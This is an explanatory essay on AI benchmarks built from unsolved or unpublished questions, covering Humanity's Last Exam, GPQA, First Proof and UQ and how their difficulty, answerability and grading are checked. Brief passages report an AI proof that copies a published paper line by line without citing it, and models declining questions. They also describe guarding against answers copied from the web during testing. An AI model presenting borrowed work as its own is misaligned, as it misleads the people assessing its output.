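# Benchmarks built from questions that human experts have not solved: how the questions are tested for difficulty, answerability and objectivity

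## What makes a question fit for a benchmark of unsolved questions

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare systems. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks are mostly questions. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design as a chain of dataset, answer key and grading, in which people write the questions, record the correct answers in the key, and mark the models' replies against it. Once the key exists, a program can mark thousands of replies without anyone having to work out the answers again.

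Some benchmark builders now try to do without an answer key. They use open questions, which nobody is known to have answered correctly. Examples include an unproved conjecture in number theory and a web forum post asking for the title of a half-remembered comic, if no reader ever identified it.

### Why builders turned to open questions

The main reason is saturation, which happens when the leading models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) shows how quickly a hard test can move towards that point. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published it with 2,500 questions that experts had written and answered, and that leading models had failed. The best model they ran on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%, and they thought it plausible that some model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that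 OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web, reached 26.6% within weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model from Anthropic, scored 64.7% with tools, according to a web summary of results also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

The first and last of those scores are not quite comparable, since o1 had no tools. Mythos Preview could search the web, fetch pages, run code, and condense its earlier work so that it could continue for up to three million tokens (word fragments). Without these tools it still scored 56.8%, so most of the climb from 8% came from better models. Refusals also make scores a little harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, scored 53% in independent testing although it declined to answer 9% of the questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The starting score was low partly by design, as Phan and colleagues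 acknowledge, because they had removed questions that models could answer. Even so, models made most of the possible improvement on the test in less than two years.

An exam can include only questions whose answers somebody already knows, which makes each harder exam more difficult to build. Marro and colleagues observe that in mathematics, each generation of benchmarks has needed more specialised authors and more effort to check, and has saturated sooner. They describe a stage they call the post-comprehension regime, in which people can no longer reliably do at least one of four things: write questions that challenge the best models, confirm a proposed answer, evaluate a whole solution, or tell a difficult question from one that is ambiguous or badly posed.

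Nie and colleagues add an argument about realism. Exam questions are written to be difficult, by people who don't need the answers. Questions from ordinary users do reflect a need, but they tend to be easy and common. An open question that someone really wanted answered can be both hard and useful, and solving it is valuable whatever the model's rank on a leaderboard. A truly open question also has no answer for a model to copy. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on HLE with web access, it had to block sites known to discuss the test and have a second model check the transcripts for answers copied from the web.

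### Six properties, and how a question can lack just one

A benchmark of unsolved questions has no answer key, so its builder must show in other ways that each question belongs in it. Nie and colleagues used a model to filter their candidate questions and gave it unusually explicit definitions, which most of the definitions below follow.

A question can meet every condition below and still interest almost nobody. One example is which digit stands in the 10²⁰th place after the decimal point of π. No expert or model has calculated π anywhere near that far, but a long enough calculation would settle the answer. The wording is unambiguous, and any proposed digit is either right or wrong.

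A question is *well-defined* if an expert could reasonably read it in only one way. The example would lose this property if it were shortened to "What is the 10²⁰th digit of π?", because some readers would count the 3 before the decimal point and others wouldn't. On either reading, the question would still be hard, open and objective, with a definite answer that a calculation could reach.

A question is *answerable in principle* if it is logically sound and free of false premises, so that a definite answer could exist and be found. "What was the first word that Julius Caesar spoke on his eighteenth birthday?" is clear and has only one correct answer, but it fails this test because the evidence is permanently lost. Nie and colleagues reject questions that depend on unobtainable information, contradict themselves, or rest on a demonstrably false premise. False premises can be hard to spot in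 mathematics. For example, a request for the smallest number with some property has no answer if no number has that property, and the person asking may have no way to tell.

*Expert solvability* is the estimated probability that specialists could answer a question correctly. Benchmark builders want it to be low, because a question can be unsolved without being difficult for specialists. For example, a timber specialist could identify the wood used for the pulpit in a particular village church from a shaving, but nobody has ever sent one to a specialist. Models fail the question because they have no text or photograph to work from. Nie and colleagues accept a question if the average of three model estimates of its expert solvability is 70% or less. This limit is generous, since it can admit questions that specialists would more likely than not solve.

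A question is *objective* if a marker can judge an answer right or wrong by a clear standard, not by taste. "Which cause did most to bring down the Bronze Age cities of the eastern Mediterranean?" is not objective, even though historians understand it and still dispute it, it contains no false premise, and models have not settled it. Two competent markers who agreed on every fact could still disagree about which cause "did most", and more evidence might not resolve their disagreement.

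The builder also wants a question that *strong models fail*. The usual test, model screening, is to give the candidate question to a strong model and reject it if the model answers correctly. The question's wording can't show whether it has this property, which depends on which model tries and when. For example, suppose specialists had searched for years for three whole numbers, positive or negative, whose cubes add up to 114, and a model then found them on its first attempt. The question would have had all the other properties until then. Anyone with a computer could check those numbers, but nobody can confirm a model's answer to most open questions, so the builder has to estimate whether it is correct. Nie and colleagues had one model attempt each question and a second model judge how likely the attempt was to be correct, and they dropped the question when the average estimate exceeded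 40%.

Last, the question should be *open in fact*, meaning that nobody has answered it anywhere, not just on the page where the builder found it. Most historians and every model might fail to answer "What was the name of the ferryman who drowned in this village in the flood of 1743?", yet the name could be in a pamphlet that a local society printed in 1911. Nie and colleagues found a real case among their candidate questions. A forum user had asked for the title of a comic in which astronauts on Jupiter's moon Europa are thrown into the future, and no one had replied. The researchers identified it as a *Jeff Hawke* story from 1971, with the help of a website that described the plot.

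These properties overlap more in working filters than in the invented examples. Under the instructions that Nie and colleagues wrote, a question is answerable only if the problem is well defined and the solution can be verified, so a vague question can fail on two or three counts at once. This overlap matters little when the aim is only to remove bad questions, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know why a question failed, because the remedies differ. An author can fix an ambiguous question by rewording it, but rewording can't make the question about what Caesar said answerable.

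### What is lost with the answer key

An answer key helps establish most of these properties at once. If the builder has a worked solution, the question has an answer that at least one person could find. If other experts read the question and reach the same solution, the question is probably clearly worded and can probably be marked objectively. Graders can then compare every reply with that solution to see which models failed. Keys sometimes contain mistakes, but a reviewer who suspects one has a specific solution to check.

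Without an answer key, each of these facts needs its own evidence. Readers can confirm that a question is clear, but understanding a question does not show that it has an answer. A long record of failed attempts suggests difficulty, but we would expect the same record if nobody could answer the question. Model scores do not help, since models score zero on impossible questions and profound ones alike. This makes the fourth of Marro and colleagues' conditions, the inability to tell challenge from ambiguity, a particular problem for benchmarks of open questions.

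A person or program then has to grade the replies without an answer key, and may accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. Suppose models give 100 replies, of which 20 are correct. A strict grader accepts 10 replies, 8 of them correct, so its precision is 8/10, or 80%, and its recall is 8/20, or 40%. A lenient grader accepts 45 replies, 18 of them correct, so its precision is 40% and its recall is 90%.

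Nie and colleagues put precision first for open questions because wrong answers to them often look promising, and every answer a program accepts goes on to a human expert, whose time is expensive. Precision is also the harder of the two to get, because so few replies are correct. Suppose only 2 of the 100 replies are correct, which is realistic when the questions are very hard, and the grader accepts both of them along with 5 of the 98 wrong ones. It has judged 95 of the 100 replies correctly, but only 2 of the 7 it accepted are correct, a precision of about 29%. Harder questions get fewer correct replies, so a grader has to be more reliable to reach the same precision.

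Nobody can calculate either number without knowing which replies are correct. Nie and colleagues' benchmark has no answer key, so they tested their graders on HLE questions, for which they had the answers.

In mathematics, Lean partly solves the problem of checking a proof that nobody knew beforehand. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a mathematical statement and its proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. If the check succeeds, the statement follows from the axioms, and nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the proof. Nie and colleagues mention Lean as a stronger check than their own graders in the fields where it applies. However, Lean cannot guarantee that the formal statement means what the original question meant. Marro and colleagues make a similar point about formal tools in general, noting that someone must still confirm that their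 input is well specified.

Unsolved questions have no answer key, and benchmark builders have dealt with this in four main ways. One is to have experts write questions at the edge of their fields whose answers they already know, as HLE did, which provides a key but means the questions are not unsolved. Another is to collect questions that members of the public asked and nobody answered. Nie and colleagues did this for their benchmark UQ, which has 500 questions from the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites. A third is to use only open problems whose solutions a computer can check, by calculation or by formal proof. The fourth, used by Marro and colleagues, is to have models write questions for one another and challenge one another's answers, while people rule only on the specific errors that the models and an automated panel of judges cannot settle.

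## The case for questions whose authors already know the answer

The best reason for using questions with known answers is that a model's failure is then easy to interpret. In 2026 the mathematics project First Proof asked four AI systems to prove a statement about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and none of them made substantial progress. Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, had proved the statement as a postdoctoral researcher in about two weeks of part-time work. The systems therefore could not have failed because the statement was false or impossible to prove, which would be a possible explanation with an open question.

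A key also makes marking easy if the answers are short. For HLE, Phan and colleagues had a small model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compare each final answer with the key and accept equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

An answer key means that at least one expert has answered the question, so builders need separate evidence that it is hard for experts. For GPQA, a science benchmark from 2023, other specialists attempted the questions. First Proof's organisers chose results so new that nobody had published them. For HLE, the evidence was mostly that models failed the questions and reviewers judged them advanced enough.

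### GPQA: asking other specialists

Rein and colleagues built GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", from 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A question is Google-proof if capable people outside the field usually get it wrong, even with a search engine and plenty of time.

A specialist wrote each question and supplied the answer. Two other specialists in the same field then tried the question, to test whether it had one defensible answer. The first worked without seeing the writer's answer and commented on the question, and the writer revised it before the second tried it. Finally, skilled people from outside the field attempted the question with unrestricted web access, spending more than half an hour on average, to test whether finding the answer took expertise.

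The specialists, who held or were working towards doctorates in the field, chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The outsiders chose it 34% of the time, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing would give 25%.

Rein and colleagues measured objectivity by how often specialists agreed with the answer key, which was 65% of the time. The 35% disagreement overstates the share of questions with a wrong key or a second defensible answer, because specialists make mistakes, and two people in the same subfield can know quite different things. When Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the specialists recognised in retrospect, agreement rose to 74%. The remaining 26% includes both faulty questions and mistakes the specialists didn't recognise, in unknown proportions.

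The strictest subset, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Two people guessing at random would both match the key only one time in sixteen, so this agreement is good evidence that the key is right. However, the rule also removes any question that only one specialist could answer, and some of those were probably sound but very hard. Testing objectivity through agreement therefore limits how difficult the questions can be, because a question that only its author can answer could never qualify.

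Models can now answer most questions at this level. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared. Two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, scored about 85% to 87% on Diamond, according to the research group Epoch AI.

### Humanity's Last Exam: many authors and quick reviews

Phan and colleagues drew on far more people for HLE, taking questions from nearly 1,000 contributors at over 500 institutions. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had to send a short answer and a detailed explanation with every question. Questions had to be precise, unambiguous, solvable, and impossible to answer with a simple search. One published question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

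The organisers tested each question on AI models before any human reviewed it. Text questions went to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions with an image went to four. A question that required an exact written answer passed only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of the questions went on to human reviewers.

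Human review had two rounds. In the first, people with graduate degrees in the relevant field scored each question from 0 to 5 and sent comments to its author, who could then improve the question. Each question received one to three of these reviews. In the second round, the organisers and the most thorough first-round reviewers scored the better questions again and chose the final set. The 2,500 questions in the public exam are about a fifth of those that reached the reviewers. The organisers also keep a private set to check whether models do better on the public questions only because they have trained on them.

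The written instructions for reviewers set out much the same criteria as the definitions that Nie and colleagues later gave their filtering model. A question had to have an "objectively correct, univocal answer", meaning a single answer with no room for interpretation, and the answer had to be "known or solvable". Reviewers had to give zero to questions about morality and to requests such as "Explain why..." or "Give a proof of...", because the organisers had no way to mark the replies properly. Questions about law needed a date, such as "as of 2024", since the law can change.

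The organisers expected a review under these rules to take three to five minutes, and did not expect reviewers to verify an author's explanation fully if that would take longer than five. An HLE key is therefore weaker evidence of the correct answer than a GPQA key, because two specialists had to work through every GPQA question, whereas an HLE answer could enter the exam without a reviewer fully verifying it. Later audits estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% of HLE's public set.

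Some of this weakness comes from Phan and colleagues' choice to seek questions based on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders often can't check against the literature. Rein and colleagues' procedure would tend to remove these questions. But HLE's selection process did not measure how often other specialists could answer the questions it kept, so the claim that HLE is hard for people rests on the reviewers' impressions.

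### First Proof: results that nobody had published

HLE excludes requests for proofs, although proofs are the main product of mathematical research. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether AI systems could produce them. They published ten questions from their own research, each of which they had already answered with a proof of about five pages or less. One is whether every network contains a fairly large group of points that are only weakly linked to one another, in a precise sense.

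The questions come from unpublished results because models have become very good at searching the literature. As with an open question, a model has no published solution to copy, but the question's author knows the answer.

To choose the ten questions, Abouzaid and colleagues tried about 20 on the best public models from Google and OpenAI. They kept a question only if these trials turned up no earlier answer that its author had missed, and if the models could restate it in their own words from a one-page description. A question could stay even if the models solved it, because the team wanted to find the boundary between questions that models could and couldn't solve. The team posted the answers online in encrypted form and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions.

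Abouzaid and colleagues did not consider this first batch a benchmark because it was too small and had no marking scheme, and a question can have several correct proofs. Letting anyone take part also caused problems. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet and couldn't always tell how much a mathematician had guided the AI. AI companies' internal systems far outperformed their public models, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, but the companies' methods were opaque.

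Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a much stricter test in *First Proof Second Batch*. They asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Contributors could not discuss the problems with an AI system unless the provider stored none of the text, and they agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. Before the test, contributors wrote down what was new in their proof, how it worked and how difficult the problem was.

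Another expert then checked each contributor's proof. A specialist can often follow a proof that they would never have found, so this check can support the answer key even if only the contributor could have solved the problem. It therefore avoids the limit on difficulty in GPQA's procedure.

In preliminary tests, contributors gave their problems to several models, including versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with 30 minutes for each attempt. The models solved none of the ten problems that went into the benchmark. The organisers dropped two other candidates because a model immediately reduced one to a published result, and a model's search found a reference from which the answer to the other followed quickly. The organisers could not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in these tests because OpenAI did not offer it without data storage. That model later solved five of the ten problems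 in the main test.

For that test, the organisers ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times and has it check and improve its work. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton.

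Thirty experts, three for each problem, refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three experts read each solution, and the editors combined their reports to give it one of four verdicts.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
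| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil's row adds up to nine because OpenAI server errors left it without a solution to one problem. The organisers counted the first two verdicts as passes, so ProofCouncil passed six problems, UCLA and ChatGPT five each, and Momus one. Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system.

### When a proof is nearly right

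Of the 17 passes, 12 were for solutions that needed minor revisions. If only essentially flawless solutions counted, the number of solved problems would fall from seven to three, and ProofCouncil's score from six to two. The results therefore depend heavily on the line between minor and major revisions. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees who found a gap to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge repairing it. The revision was minor if the referee felt sure enough of the repair not to need to review it.

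This rule is sensible and similar to what journals do, but it requires referees to predict how a repair would go. Howlett called the threshold "somewhat murky" and gave the best system's score as six or seven because some answers were borderline. ProofCouncil's missing solution adds to the uncertainty. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil's main model, solved that problem essentially flawlessly, and the organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have done the same. With only ten problems, each such decision moves a score by ten percentage points.

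The organisers also had to decide what counts as a flaw. Richard Schwartz had contributed a variant of his own published theorem about Möbius bands, the loops made by joining the ends of a strip of paper after a half twist. ProofCouncil's solution followed Schwartz's paper, in places line by line and with the same labels, without citing it. The organisers thought a journal would probably reject a human author's paper for this. They still asked only for minor revisions, because they had told referees to rate a correct and comprehensible solution no lower than that, however bad its citations.

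A mistake of a few words could invalidate a solution. On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows negligible exceptions. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions, so all three referees recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

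Because the referees knew the answers, they could reject two of Momus's solutions, which tried to prove the opposite of the truth, without looking for the faulty step. Knowing the answer helped much less on a problem that asked for an interpretation of certain coefficients as counts of objects. ProofCouncil, UCLA and ChatGPT each gave a different interpretation, and all three passed even though none matched the contributors'. Referees had to work through every proof, so marking 39 solutions took 30 specialists. Benchmark builders can avoid this work by asking for short answers, even at research level. FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that Abouzaid and colleagues discuss, requires every final answer to be a number or a formula that a program can check.

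The contributors' own answer could also be incomplete. One problem asked for which probabilities *p* an inequality about weighted coin flips always holds. The contributors had proved it for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected it might hold for every *p* up to 1/3, but thought proving this could be about as hard as fully settling a conjecture that has stood for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil did not find the contributors' result, but it proved the inequality for two infinite families of fractions, one of them apparently new, and showed that it fails for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees asked for minor revisions, which counted as a pass, although nobody has fully answered the question as literally worded.

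The organisers changed the marking for a third batch in October 2026. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026), so a poor list of references no longer affected the verdict on the mathematics. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). The negative scores gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they had no good answer. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three right.

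ProofCouncil, now using newer models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for a total of $36, although referees found the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. First Proof (2026) reports that each problem was solved by at least one system, and that the human proofs were up to 12 pages long this time. It also says that ProofCouncil improved by two problems, which is true only if the problem it lost to the server errors counts as solved in the second batch.

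### The objection that the questions are contrived and already solved

Nie and colleagues object to exams in general because the question writers aim for difficulty and do not need the answers. The same objection can be made about HLE, which paid its question writers for questions that models had failed and that few people would ever need to ask. Phan and colleagues partly accept this, writing that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

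This objection is weaker against First Proof, because its problems came out of research that mathematicians were already doing. But Abouzaid and colleagues overstate how representative the problems are when they describe the first batch as a sample from the "true distribution" of questions that mathematicians are working on. They took only questions with short proofs and one-page statements, and most were lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger works. They considered the main results of those works beyond current systems. In the second batch, Schwartz reformulated a published theorem so that a system could not simply apply it, and three systems solved the new version by adapting the old proof. Builders who want a more representative sample can collect problems from recent papers instead of asking contributors to choose them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does this with randomly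 sampled conjectures, to capture mathematics "in the wild".

A system can also find something new on a problem that someone has already solved. On the problem about random processes, ProofCouncil's method differed from the human one and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Solved problems also allow a comparison with human solving time that open questions don't, because the contributors can say how long they took.

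The problem that Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy contributed came out of four to five months of serious work, yet two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. No system solved Guth's problem, which took two weeks of part-time work. These times are rough, and a reader who knows the right papers might need much less. One referee thought a suitably well-read expert could solve in a few hours a problem that had taken its contributors several days. Even so, the results suggest that human effort is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for models. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested another explanation in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026): the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

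The objection is stronger for the hardest problems. A test made only of solved problems cannot show whether a system can solve one that nobody has solved. In May 2026, the month before the second-batch results, an OpenAI chatbot solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, as Castelvecchi notes. ChatGPT's score of five out of ten did not indicate that an OpenAI system could do this.

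Suitable questions are also hard to supply. Each batch needs new results, because the organisers publish the problems and cannot use them again. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

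## The case for questions that people asked and nobody answered

Question-and-answer websites have far more unanswered questions than experts could write for a benchmark. On the Stack Exchange sites, which cover subjects from mathematics to mythology, anyone can post a question, and other users can answer it, comment on it, or vote it up or down. Nie and colleagues collected about three million unanswered questions from 80 of these sites and chose 500 of them for UQ.

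The benchmark came out in August 2025, with more than 7,000 other candidate questions in reserve. Its developers may replace questions as people or models solve them, and they suggest issuing a new version once experts have confirmed answers to at least 20% of the set.

The questions in UQ's *All Questions* vary widely. People asked whether a four-dimensional spacecraft with a single fixed thruster could reach any rotational velocity. They also asked for the name of a specification language that IBM used internally in the 1980s and the title of a book with an X-shaped alien the size of a continent.

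### Why an old forum question might be both hard and useful

Nie and colleagues want a benchmark to be both difficult and realistic. They consider exams contrived and most questions from ordinary users too easy. Some benchmarks are built from real use, such as Natural Questions, which draws on Google searches, and WildBench, which draws on public chatbot logs. Models that can search the web now answer most search queries. Benchmarks that rank models by users' votes also give developers a motive to manipulate the votes.

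The history of an old forum question can show that somebody wanted the answer and that other users could not easily supply it. The person who asked about the spacecraft had first posted the question on another Stack Exchange site and offered four bounties (rewards in reputation points for a good answer). The question received 29 upvotes there but no answers. People who posted questions like this years ago also had no reason to favour one AI company's model over another's.

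Nie and colleagues call UQ "difficult and realistic by construction", but they argue only that unsolved questions are *often* hard. They also filter the questions for difficulty, which would be unnecessary if every unanswered question were hard.

A question written for an exam can also turn out to be unsolved. One UQ question, about the limit of a sequence, first appeared in a mathematics test. The teacher believed that the limit existed, but then found a mistake in the proof and withdrew the problem.

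Some researchers object to measuring AI with questions meant for people, because the same question may not test the same ability in a model. Nie and colleagues reply that an answer to a UQ question is useful to the person who asked it, and they treat progress on UQ as a separate goal that complements measuring performance. That usefulness is a good reason to have models work on the questions, but a weaker reason to compare models by their scores, which depend on which 500 questions the builders chose.

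### Rules based on age, votes and wording

The first stage applies nine rules that a simple program can check.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| At least two years old | People have had time to notice and answer the question |
| At least 200 to 2,000 views, depending on the site | Removes questions that attracted little interest |
| At least 5 to 75 net upvotes (upvotes minus downvotes), depending on the site | Removes questions that few readers thought worthwhile |
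| No more than 5,000 views per vote | Removes questions that draw visitors but few votes, which tend to be generic or poorly specified |
| In the top 10% of the site's unanswered questions by votes | Raises quality on very large sites, such as Mathematics |
| No answers at all | Makes it more likely that the question is unsolved |
| No "why" in the title | Such questions can be open-ended or subjective, which makes answers hard to check |
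| No images in the question | The benchmark is for language models |
| No tags such as "homework", "advice", "policy" or "recommendation" | Removes off-topic questions |

These rules reduced the three million questions to 33,916, or 1.13%. Some rules remove many more questions than others. The limit on views per vote is loose, since a question with only five votes could have 25,000 views and still pass.

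Many questions on Stack Exchange have answers that the person asking never accepted. Nie and colleagues exclude all of these questions because one of the answers might be right. This also removes hard questions that have received only a hopeless attempt, but with three million questions to choose from, they could lose some good ones and still have enough.

However, people can answer a question in the comments, and the rule does not count those answers. One UQ question asks whether a certain chain of number systems keeps growing forever. Nie and colleagues showed a model's answer to the person who had asked it, who approved of the answer but noted that much of it reflected points from the comments on the original post and its duplicates. The later filters could not catch such cases because they used the text of the question, not the comments.

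A question about random matrices shows how the rules work. An *n*-by-*n* matrix is a table of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns that describes a way of stretching and turning space. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches the directions that it does not turn. A matrix that rotates the plane by a quarter turn changes every direction, so its eigenvalues are complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, rather than real ones. On 27 July 2020, a user of the Mathematics site asked for the probability that a matrix has only real eigenvalues if every entry is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

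The question was about five years old when UQ appeared. It has 135 votes, according to UQ's *Probability for an matrix to have only real eigenvalues* (2020), above the highest minimum of 75. At that count, it could have had 675,000 views without exceeding the limit on views per vote. Its title does not contain "why", and its five tags are all mathematical topics, such as "probability" and "random-matrices".

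### One model answers and another judges

The second stage uses two OpenAI models. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, tries to answer each question once. Then o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it replies, receives that attempt along with the question's title, text, tags and site, and rates the question on five criteria. Nie and colleagues run this rating step three times.

They use different names for the criteria in the paper and in the prompt, which is the written instruction that o4-mini receives.

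| Name in the paper | Name in the prompt | What o4-mini decides | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | Clear | Whether an expert would know exactly what the question asks | Yes, all three times |
| Approachable | Answerable | Whether the question is logically sound and could have a definite, verifiable answer | Yes, all three times |
| Objective | Unambiguous_Answer | Whether a clear standard exists for marking an answer right or wrong | Yes, all three times |
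| Difficult by candidate correctness | Answer_Correctness | The probability that GPT-4o's attempt is correct and complete | Average of 40% or less |
| Difficult by solvability | Expert_Solve_Probability | The probability that PhDs, professors and top researchers could solve the question | Average of 70% or less |

"Approachable" here means answerable in principle, not easy.

The yes/no criteria are strict, because a question needs nine yes votes out of nine. Suppose each o4-mini vote on a sound question has a 90% chance of being yes, and the votes are independent. Only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of sound questions would pass. The real loss is probably smaller, since a model that votes yes once is likely to do so again on the same question.

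The tests based on averages are easier to pass. If o4-mini's three estimates of the probability that GPT-4o was right were 10%, 20% and 90%, the average would be 40% and the question would pass, despite the 90% estimate.

GPT-4o is also a weak model for screening, whereas HLE's screening included o1, a stronger reasoner. A UQ question could therefore pass this stage even if the best models of 2025 could answer it.

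The wording of the prompt may have affected the ratings. Nie and colleagues tell o4-mini that the benchmark is for questions that experts have not solved, and that they select only questions that are difficult and "even unsolvable by human experts". They presumably mean "unsolved", since they reject questions that are impossible to answer. Telling o4-mini which questions they want could lower its estimates of whether experts could solve a question, and so let easier questions through. Running the filter again with neutral wording would show whether this happened.

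The five ratings may also influence one another. Nie and colleagues write that they evaluated each criterion independently, but in their published prompt they ask for all five ratings at once. A poor attempt by GPT-4o could make a question look harder for experts too, although a weak model's failure is poor evidence of what a specialist could do.

### Why the fall in the scores is weak evidence

The filter kept 7,685 of the 33,916 questions (22.7%). The average estimate of expert solvability fell from 77.8% to 32.2%, and the average estimate that GPT-4o's answer was correct fell from 51.2% to 14.1%. Nie and colleagues take the second drop to mean that the questions "actually became harder".

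These averages would have fallen even if the ratings contained no information about difficulty, because Nie and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions. Suppose GPT-4o has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and o4-mini happens to rate that chance at 30% for half the questions and 70% for the other half. A filter that removes questions rated above 40% keeps only the first half, so the average rating falls from 50% to 30%. GPT-4o's real chance on the remaining questions is still 50%, and a fresh set of ratings would average about 50%.

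The real ratings probably contain some information, so the questions that passed are likely to be harder on average than those that failed. But the fall in the averages doesn't show how much harder they are. A better test would be to have specialists attempt random samples of accepted and rejected questions without knowing which were which. An easier test would be to have a different model rate both samples. Nie and colleagues later ran stronger models on the final 500 questions, and few of the models' answers passed an automated check. This is separate evidence that the questions are hard for models, but it doesn't show whether experts would find them hard.

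The average before filtering is more revealing, because nobody had yet used the ratings to select questions. All the questions had gone at least two years without an answer, yet o4-mini estimated that experts had, on average, a 77.8% chance of solving them. Unless these estimates were badly wrong, which would make them a poor basis for choosing hard questions, most of the questions that passed the rules were not especially hard for specialists.

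The starting figure of 51.2% for GPT-4o is also surprisingly high for questions that no one had answered. One likely reason is that o4-mini accepted some wrong answers, since Nie and colleagues found in other experiments that models tend to overrate answers when they judge them in a simple way. If so, the filter also discarded some hard questions because GPT-4o had given a convincing wrong answer.

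Nie and colleagues also collected 30 questions with known answers to help them design their methods for checking answers. They say these questions met the same criteria as the rest of the dataset, presumably except for the rule that a question must have no answer. If so, questions that people have already solved can pass the model filter, and a low estimate of expert solvability does not show that experts would fail to solve a question.

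### Checking the filter's decision on the random-matrix question

The random-matrix question is in UQ, so o4-mini must have given it nine yes votes and low enough averages. Simple mathematics shows that at least two of the criteria were less clear-cut than a unanimous vote suggests.

The person who asked the question added that the answer could not be 0 or 1. They reasoned that if a matrix has distinct eigenvalues, a small enough change to its entries does not affect whether the eigenvalues are all real. Matrices with only real eigenvalues and matrices with some non-real ones should therefore each have positive probability.

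This argument assumes that both kinds exist, which is false for two-by-two matrices with entries between 0 and 1. If the first row is *a*, *b* and the second row is *c*, *d*, the eigenvalues are real exactly when

(*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc* ≥ 0.

The square cannot be negative, and neither can *bc* when *b* and *c* are at least 0. The eigenvalues are therefore always real and the probability is exactly 1, as several models pointed out in their answers on UQ's page. The remark is correct for matrices with three or more rows.

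Under the prompt, o4-mini should reject a question based on a false premise. Here the mistake is in a side remark, and the question makes sense without it, so the yes votes for answerability are defensible. But the false statement, which one line of algebra can disprove, was still there after 135 net upvotes and three rounds of model review.

The range of the entries matters a great deal. If they can be anywhere between −1 and 1, *b* and *c* have the same sign half the time, and then the eigenvalues are always real. Otherwise, they are real only if (*a* − *d*)² is at least 4|*bc*|, which has a probability of 13/36. The total probability of real eigenvalues is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 13/36 = 49/72, or about 68%, as Hameed, Jain and Lakshminarayan (2015) calculated in *Real eigenvalues of non-Gaussian random matrices and their products*. They note that related probabilities come up in the physics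 of entangled quantum bits.

The criterion of being well-defined is harder to assess, because the question does not say what form the answer should take. An ideal answer would be a short formula that works for every size of matrix. Edelman, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derived one in the 1990s for entries that follow the standard normal distribution, or bell curve. In that case, the probability that all the eigenvalues of an *n*-by-*n* matrix are real is

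2^(−*n*(*n* − 1)/4).

This gives about 71% when *n* is 2, 35% when *n* is 3, and one in six million when *n* is 10. Normal entries are easier to handle because rotating the matrix does not change its probability distribution. The person who asked the question suspected that uniform entries were harder partly because they lack this symmetry.

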